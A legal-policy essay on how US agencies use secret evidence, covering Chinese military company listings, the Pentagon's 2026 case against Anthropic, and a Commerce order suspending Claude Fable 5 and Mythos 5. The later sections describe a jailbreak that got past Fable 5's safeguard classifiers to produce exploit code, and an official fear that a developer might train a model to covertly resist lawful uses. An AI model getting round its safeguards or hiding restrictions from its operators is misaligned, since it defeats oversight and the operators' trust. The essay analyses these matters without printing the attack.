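The Treasury withheld unclassified evidence to protect informants and criminal investigations, and the court treated it as classified only because the businessmen did not argue otherwise. Hazardous information is often unclassified too, so an agency with a dangerous laboratory protocol in its files could not assume that a court would protect it as strongly as a state secret. A judge would probably still find some way to keep it from the public.

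### Hesai and the right to reply first

Each year the Secretary of Defense must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The current list includes AI developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security may not sign certain contracts with listed companies, and the Energy Department may not give them certain grants or loans. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit decided two challenges to the list within four days.

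Hesai makes laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued. That October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with additional grounds. The Pentagon gave Hesai no chance to see or answer the unclassified evidence first.

In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found that the listing deprived Hesai of something due process protects, because it damaged the company's reputation and made it automatically ineligible for some government contracts. Reputational damage alone would not have been enough. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted. The court then applied the rule from the terrorism cases and *Ralls*, and concluded that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision.

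The Pentagon objected that advance warning might lead a company to hide its ties to the Chinese government, for example by moving assets into new companies. That worry is reasonable in some cases, but Hesai's shares traded publicly and the Pentagon had already listed it once, so warning it before the second listing would hardly have given it a new reason to hide anything. The court also refused to call the mistake harmless, because the second listing contained new grounds and Hesai could not have prepared its answer from the first.

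After two years in court, Hesai won the right to answer the evidence behind its 2024 listing. The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the listing in place, as it had in the terrorism cases. Cancelling it would have made little difference, because the Pentagon had listed Hesai again in June 2026. The precedent may help other companies more than it helps Hesai, and Anthropic relies on it in its own suit against the Pentagon.

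### DJI and the blacked-out section

DJI, which dominates the world market for consumer drones, had been on the list since 2022. The Pentagon never warned DJI in advance, but it gave the company a redacted report explaining the January 2025 listing. It filed the full version with the district court as evidence that only the judge could see.

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon had to find that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out all of the report's section on this except the heading. The district judge upheld the listing without reading the hidden text, relying instead on other parts of the report and on arguments from the Pentagon's lawyers.

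The D.C. Circuit rejected this approach in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). It applied the *Chenery* rule against after-the-fact reasons, which applies even when an agency's real reasons are secret. The hidden section might have been unrelated to the facts the Pentagon's lawyers later cited. The judges declined to read that section and sent the case back to the district court, which may now examine the classified record and consider whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access to it.

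Under this ruling, if an agency hides its real reason and defends its decision with a more convenient public one, a judge cannot simply accept the public reason. The judge must read the hidden reason before upholding the Pentagon's finding, but the ruling does not give DJI access to it.

DJI lost its other arguments. One challenged a mostly unredacted finding that DJI received help from China's military planning apparatus. The Pentagon relied on a news article about the subsidies and tax breaks that come with a status the Chinese government had awarded DJI. DJI's lawyers wrote in a brief that the company had never received any of this help, but the D.C. Circuit gave the claim no weight because they offered no evidence for it. If the Pentagon had notified DJI before making its decision, DJI could have sent in its accounts, which would then have been part of the record.

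DJI, however, failed to establish a right to prior notice because it used the wrong argument. It claimed that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because it held about 90% of the consumer market. It did not press the argument about government contracts that succeeded for Hesai. Both companies were on the same list and had received similar treatment, so the results differed more because of their lawyers' choices than because of any difference in principle.

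### One-sentence justifications

Congress amended the law in December 2024 to require the Pentagon to publish "the justification for inclusion" for each company on the unclassified part of the list. The amendment also expressly allows the Pentagon to submit classified grounds as evidence that only the judge sees.

The January 2025 list still gave no justifications. The Pentagon did include them in June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, but most are only a sentence or two long. Three examples show how much they vary:

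| Company | Published justification | What the company could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | "Tencent is indirectly affiliated with the PLA", China's army | Very little, because the Pentagon does not describe the link |
| Hesai | Links to the industry ministry, the army and the agency that manages state-owned companies. It also has the government's "Little Giant" designation and is in a zone for joint military and civilian industry. | Whether it has the designation, and whether it is in the zone |
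| DJI | Links to the same ministry and agency and to the People's Armed Police. It also has a "Single Champion" designation and is in, or affiliated with, such a zone. | Whether it has the designation, and whether it has any connection with a zone |

Tencent learned only the category of the Pentagon's concern. Its alleged military link could be a shareholder, a research contract or a customer, and Tencent would need different evidence to answer each. Hesai and DJI received something closer to a gist, although the Pentagon did not describe theirs either.

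Listed companies may send the Pentagon evidence and ask it to reconsider. That helps, but it comes after the listing has taken effect, and the court in *Hesai* required a chance to reply beforehand. The Pentagon also removed ten companies in the same notice without explaining why. An explanation might have helped others understand how to get off the list.

### TikTok and the unused classified evidence

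A court may not need the secret evidence if the public evidence is strong enough. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The government defended the law partly with classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) and wrote in a footnote that it had decided "without reference to the classified evidence".

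The public record was enough because TikTok did not dispute the most important facts. TikTok collected data on 170 million Americans, and Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand over that data. TikTok mainly argued that China was unlikely to demand it, but the Supreme Court deferred to Congress's judgement. Justice Gorsuch was pleased that his colleagues had ignored the secret evidence, which he said raised "obvious constitutional concerns". He suggested that Congress or the judiciary's rules committee look for a way to let the other side respond to such evidence.

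Courts cannot always decide a case without the classified evidence. The TikTok case concerned a law passed by Congress, so the justices were not limited to reasons an agency had written down. In DJI's case, the Pentagon had put its only explanation of an essential finding in the blacked-out section, so a judge who ignored that section would have had no explanation of the finding to review. An agency that wants to avoid a fight over secret evidence should therefore check, before it decides, whether its unclassified reasons would be enough to support the decision.

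### Can a company answer evidence it has not seen?

The main objection to the D.C. Circuit's compromise is that the company may be unable to answer the evidence that decided the case. Showing that evidence only to a judge does not fully solve this, because judges mostly check whether the evidence would support the decision if it were true. The D.C. Circuit said in 2001 that its job in such cases was to decide whether the Secretary of State had enough information "on the face of things". Suppose a classified report wrongly places a company's engineer at a Chinese military laboratory in March, when she was on maternity leave. The company would spot the error at once if it saw the report, but the judge has no way of knowing about it.

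The government replies that even small details can expose its sources and methods. Judges are poorly equipped to dispute this, because a document that looks unimportant to them might make "all too much sense to a foreign counterintelligence specialist", as the D.C. Circuit put it, quoting an earlier case. This is a good reason not to hand over the evidence itself.

That argument is weaker against giving a gist, and agencies could often have disclosed more than they first did. CFIUS showed Ralls nothing for two years and then produced thousands of unclassified pages. The State Department declassified more evidence while the People's Mojahedin was in court, and the Treasury wrote its first summary for Fares within a day of his lawsuit. The delays may be partly because declassification is slow, since several agencies may need to agree. But the D.C. Circuit held that time pressure could not override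 constitutional rights, and these agencies disclosed more only after someone sued them.

Sometimes even a gist of the evidence would expose the source. In those cases, a security-cleared lawyer could read the evidence on the company's behalf and point out gaps that a judge might miss. But the lawyer still could not ask the engineer where she was in March without revealing the allegation. Britain has a standing system of special advocates for such cases, while American courts arrange something case by case.

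If the district judge upholds the Pentagon's finding against DJI based only on the blacked-out section, the listing will depend on evidence that DJI has never been able to answer. The D.C. Circuit left undecided in 2010 whether the Constitution allows this. DJI has already lost its due process claim, so that question may have to wait for another company's case.

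## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, 2026

The Pentagon kept almost nothing secret from the courts in its dispute with Anthropic. It publicly filed the whole administrative record behind its decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk, so a judge could compare the reasons officials gave with what they had written and done at the time. She concluded that the reasons appeared to be a pretext. A month later, two of the three judges on another court accepted largely the same reasons.

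### Two restrictions on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses that it denied ordinary customers, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

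On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new title for the Secretary of Defense), gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, its contractors and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

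### The announcement and the reasons

The dates below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

| Date | What officials did | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with it. | Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military and had shown "arrogance and betrayal". |
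| 2 March | Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum. | Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and it had grown "increasingly hostile" in the press. |
| 3 March | Hegseth signed the formal determination. | He adopted a recommendation based on Michael's memorandum. |
| 4 March | Anthropic received a letter from Hegseth. | Claude presented a supply-chain risk, and less intrusive measures were "not reasonably available". |
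| 17 March | Michael signed a declaration for the court. | Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. |
| 24 March | Michael signed a second declaration. | The danger lay in future updates to the model. |

In its letter of 4 March, the Pentagon told Anthropic only the category of its concern. It offered Anthropic thirty days to appeal, but the company could not have appealed usefully because it did not see Michael's memorandum until after it had sued on 9 March.

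Some of the later grounds could not have influenced the decision. In his first declaration, Michael cited a leaked message in which Amodei told employees that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "straight up lies". The government's index dates the article about that message to 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination. *Chenery* forbids this kind of after-the-fact reason.

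### What section 3252 requires

Hegseth acted under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress enacted because it feared that foreign suppliers might plant malicious code in military systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must:

1. consult procurement officials or other relevant officials
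2. find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available
3. notify committees of Congress, explaining which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work

The Pentagon's regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

None of these steps gives the supplier a chance to reply. Lin thought this was probably because Congress had foreign adversaries in mind, who usually have no due process rights. Congress instead relied on readers inside government, much as Deeks recommends.

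The law also lets the Secretary withhold the basis for an exclusion if he finds in writing that disclosing it would be more dangerous than withholding it. When he does this, no federal court may review action he takes "under such authority". Lawfare pointed out that this phrase may cover only the decision to withhold information, in which case a court could still review the exclusion. If the phrase also covers the exclusion, a Secretary could escape review by declaring his reasons secret, and he would have a motive to do so even when disclosing them would be harmless.

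### Judge Lin's findings on the reasons

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She set the designation aside and barred agencies from enforcing it, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The timing of the memorandum was part of the evidence of pretext. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The Supreme Court accepted in 2022 that officials may prefer an outcome before they analyse it, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering a policy. Lin contrasted that with the Pentagon's two business days. The only earlier document supporting the designation was a contractor's report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

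Hegseth said that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nobody had written down which measures the Pentagon considered. An obvious one was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government argued in court that this would not have prevented Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memorandum, and existing rules restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

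The readers inside government did not catch the omission. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the explanation the law requires, and the committees did not ask for more. Michael provided the risk assessment instead of the under secretary for intelligence. He said his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed its regulation. The official trying to win the negotiation had thus replaced an independent reader.

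A technical mistake did the most damage to the Pentagon's case. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Two Anthropic executives testified that once Claude is installed on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users type. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. Although this evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, the government did not rebut it and eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". Lin concluded that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had asked.

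Lin relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier, and found that the Pentagon should have shown Anthropic its unclassified evidence and let it reply before acting. The government did not show that the matter was too urgent for this. The Pentagon planned to go on using Claude for up to six months, and the case was unlike freezing the money of a suspected terrorist group, which might move it if warned. The remaining worry, that a future version might contain something harmful, was not urgent either, because the Pentagon decides when to install new versions.

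The Pentagon also did not need secrecy. It cited its power under section 3252 to limit disclosure, but gave no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from notifying Anthropic. It later put the entire administrative record on the court's public docket, including the memorandum it had not shown Anthropic in March.

Finally, officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage:

- The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and had recorded no supply-chain concern about it before March.
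- Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude.
- On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."
- In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and agencies reportedly began using it.

Michael's email is the strongest evidence, because he wrote both documents within two days of each other. The cooperation over Mythos is weaker evidence, because an agency might reasonably use a model to look for security flaws while keeping its maker away from weapons.

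The government also weakened its own case by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have reduced the risk, yet Hegseth had threatened to designate the company only if it refused to sign.

### The free-speech ruling

Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. This finding concerns motive, so a careful and accurate memorandum from Michael in January would not have made the designation lawful if officials had imposed it because of what Anthropic said in public. The department could also have lost for failing to consider alternatives, even if Anthropic's opinions had played no part in its decision.

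Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own explanations. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government replied that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted even stricter terms for two years without raising that concern.

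The two parts of the ruling give officials conflicting incentives. Officials lose in court if they explain a decision too little, but a frank explanation may reveal an unlawful motive. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell them to write a long memorandum and avoid posting about the decision on social media.

### The Pentagon's case for deference

The Pentagon's best argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to disclose every restriction in its models. A supplier that thinks some lawful military uses are wrong has a motive to train its next model to resist them. Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether it was trained this way, and testing might miss a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) diary of the July hearing, reports that the government distrusted the company and feared undisclosed guardrails.

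Michael cited three incidents in support. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. A commander could reasonably find that intolerable. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

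The government added that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about suppliers because courts lack the expertise to make them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

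These are good reasons to buy from someone else. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic was an adversary likely to commit sabotage, since it had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. They also cannot justify the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to impose it.

### The second designation and the D.C. Circuit

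Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or manipulate a product. It normally entitles the supplier to advance notice and thirty days to reply, but an agency can postpone those steps if it finds an urgent national security need. Challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, where Anthropic filed its second case on the same day as its first.

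In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. They did not decide whether the Pentagon's reasons were sound. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges acknowledged "novel and difficult questions", including some about urgency and the shortened procedure.

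At the argument in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to every large AI model, including those from the Pentagon's other suppliers, so they cannot by themselves explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, criticised Hegseth's decision.

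The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and upheld it in early June. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that Anthropic complained it had not heard about the decision sooner.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion and described reasons drawn largely from Michael's memorandum. The majority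 also held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit.

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different definitions. Lin had to ask whether Anthropic was an adversary that might turn to sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit could ask only whether someone might manipulate the product. They also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon. Lin compared its stated fear with its conduct and did not believe it. The majority considered the fear reasonable and thought weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job.

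Lin's ruling helped Anthropic less than it first appeared to, because the D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work. A government lawyer had said the removal would be complete by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The government had also appealed against Lin's temporary injunction from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

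On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

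### Can a duty to explain expose a pretext?

Lin could test the Pentagon's reasons because Anthropic had read them. If Hegseth had kept the file secret, a judge reading it alone could still have seen that Michael wrote his memorandum after the announcement and that nobody discussed alternatives. But she would probably not have known that Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, since nothing in the file explained how Claude works once installed. She would not have seen Michael's friendly email either, because the government left it out of the administrative record and Anthropic supplied it.

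The explanation also came too late to prevent some of the harm. By the time Lin issued a temporary injunction, 27 days after the posts, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had replaced Claude with a rival model for its work on a government contract. A letter in February setting out Michael's concerns would have taken the Pentagon very little effort.

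A better-prepared department could have satisfied most of Lin's requirements and still punished Anthropic by writing the memorandum first, listing and rejecting some alternatives, waiting six weeks and avoiding insults. Even then, the duty to explain might have had some value, because a proper risk assessment would have involved officials with no stake in the negotiation, and one of them might have noticed that the main danger was imaginary. But this is far from certain, because staff in the census case worked hard to find a rationale for a decision their superior had already made.

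The Pentagon's most specific claim, that Anthropic could switch off an installed model, was the easiest to refute. Anthropic could show that it had no way to do this, but it could not prove that it deserved to be trusted. The Pentagon abandoned that claim, relied on distrust instead, and won in the D.C. Circuit. If courts accept distrust as a sufficient reason, agencies will learn to give vague reasons. A court could discourage this by requiring an agency to identify the conduct that made it distrust a company and to let the company respond before the agency decides. Michael named several incidents, and Anthropic had answers to most of them, but nobody asked for those answers until the case was in court.

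## The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone. In his letter, Lutnick cited laws and threatened penalties but did not explain what was wrong with the models. The Pentagon, by contrast, had written a memorandum that a judge could compare with other evidence.

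### From launch to shutdown and back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying system. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and released it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Most of the dates below come from two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

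| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21pm Eastern Time. Anthropic disables both models within hours. |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter. |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5. |

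Press accounts of the shutdown's length range from two weeks to about three. By Anthropic's dates, the order lasted 18 days and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

### How an is-informed letter works

Companies normally find out whether they need an export licence by reading published rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also privately tell one company that it now needs a licence, by sending it an is-informed letter. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would usually involve. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government does not publish the letters, but broader public restrictions often follow them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls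 Directive”* (2026).

Withholding reasons does less damage in a typical chip case. The letter names certain customers, and the chipmaker can usually guess why the government objects to them. The chipmaker also keeps selling the same chip to everyone else.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the is-informed letters imposing a licence requirement do not need those departments' approval. He confirmed that the order against Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Commerce Department therefore issued the order without the critical readers inside government whom Deeks recommends when reasons must stay secret.

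The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind these letters, also exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to state the grounds for refusing a request and the ordinary court review that produced *State Farm*. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or denied it due process. Anthropic might have been able to demand the unclassified evidence under *Ralls*, but it complied and negotiated instead.

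### Why everyone lost access

Under US export law, an American company that gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States may be treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter applied the idea to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US citizens and lawful permanent residents could still use the models.

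Anthropic had no reliable way to tell these groups apart in real time. A customer who logs in from Ohio might be a citizen or a Canadian student, and neither an email address nor a credit card number shows which. The letter took effect immediately and threatened criminal and civil penalties, so every reply to an unverified user could have been an offence.

Lutnick may not have expected an order about foreigners to cut off Americans too. But Anthropic announced this effect the same evening, and he left the order unchanged for two weeks, so by then he had at least accepted it.

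### What the letter cited and left out

The letter relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the bureau to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

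Lutnick also set out how to apply for a licence and said the requirement would last until further notice. But he gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not identify any military-intelligence use the models made possible. He also did not explain why a rule about particular countries required a ban on Canadians and Britons.

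Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the risk in the public record, given the models' reported offensive capabilities. But it calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The letter also left unanswered whether remote access to a model counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet exchanges prompts and replies with it but never sees the model's weights or source code. The bureau had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

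The department could have argued that repeated access gives away the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters with an analogy to software, where a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat showing that program to a foreigner as a deemed export. The argument for the order is respectable but uncertain. The legal reasoning involves no hazardous information, so the department could have published it in full on 12 June without helping hackers.

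### Two accounts of the bypass

The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that made Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the most detailed public account of the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises.

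| | Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was it? | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". | It was a narrow finding that exposed routine defensive work. |
| Who supplied the evidence? | A "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides | Amazon researchers. The government itself had given Anthropic only verbal evidence by 12 June. |
| What happened before the order? | The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. | Its two posts do not mention such a request. |
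| Why did the government act? | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety. | The government had misunderstood the finding. |

Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with other models. It reported that less capable systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If that is right, attackers could get everything in Amazon's report from other models even with Fable 5 switched off.

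Anthropic also explained why a bypass might look worse than it is. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor bypass only gets answers to requests within that margin. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

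But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake. Matching the outputs in one report also does not show what else the same technique might get Fable 5 to produce. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same system with fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. An official who learned that researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards could reasonably worry about what a hostile intelligence service might achieve with more time.

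Anthropic's first statement was also milder than its second. On 12 June the company described a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the code for exploiting one of them until 30 June. It may not have known about the code at first, although it had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. During the shutdown, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, so a fix was feasible within about two weeks. This is consistent with Sacks's claim that the company could have acted sooner. It is equally consistent with Anthropic having heard a vague complaint by telephone and decided that a fix was not worth wrongly blocking more ordinary programming requests, as the new classifier does.

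Neither account explains why the order covered Mythos 5. A method of evading Fable 5's safeguards gives nothing new to a trusted partner who already has the less restricted model. The government may have had a separate concern about some of those partners, but Lutnick did not state one in his letter.

### Explanations in instalments

Outsiders had to piece together the government's reasons from several sources. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. Sacks's account followed within days, though he no longer held the White House post. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to comment when Bloomberg published the letter.

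Hegseth, whose department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. His comment gave people a reason to suspect the order was revenge, as did reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Neither the comment nor the reports show that Lutnick shared Hegseth's motive.

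Fortune (2026) reported that when the department lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. "Alignment" could mean that the model now behaved as intended or that the company had become more cooperative, and readers could not tell which had led the department to lift the controls.

Kessler gave the first detailed official explanation under questioning in July, after the order had ended. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told Representative Pramila Jayapal, and he said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

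His answer makes the order sound more careful, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement two weeks earlier that researchers at the same center had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two statements could both be true if the center tested the old safeguards only after the order, or if officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model. A written assessment dated before 5:21pm on 12 June would show whether Kessler was describing the original reason or one that officials found afterwards.

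### What the hazard could justify withholding

Publishing the exact prompts while Fable 5 was online would have helped attackers, and even during the shutdown the prompts might have worked on other companies' models. That risk justified withholding them from the public but not from Anthropic, which had to know the method to block it. Security researchers routinely send such findings privately to a product's maker. Giving Anthropic the evidence in writing on 12 June would probably have avoided several days of argument.

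The category of concern was much less sensitive. Announcing a bypass can tempt others to look for it (an attention hazard), but by Friday night the shutdown had made Fable 5 unavailable to attackers, and Anthropic had publicly guessed the category. Further official silence mainly prevented people from learning whether that guess was correct.

Secrecy about the standard is the hardest to defend. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". The department could have stated a general rule, for example that it acts when a bypass gives users dangerous abilities they cannot get from other available models. Such a rule would not reveal the test questions, which need protection because developers who had seen them could train a model to pass.

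Anthropic could have answered that rule with its comparison. If the rule was instead that any bypass is unacceptable, the department would have had to restrict other companies' models as well, assuming Anthropic is right to suspect that no developer can yet prevent every bypass. Anthropic warned that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". By stating no rule, the department avoided committing to either position.

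Nearly complete public silence would have been right in one scenario. If US spies had learned that a foreign military was already using the bypass, even a gist might have exposed the source, and the letter's reference to military intelligence would make more sense. The department still could have briefed someone at Anthropic with a security clearance, since the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Nothing officials later said in public suggests that this scenario occurred.

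### The defence from urgency

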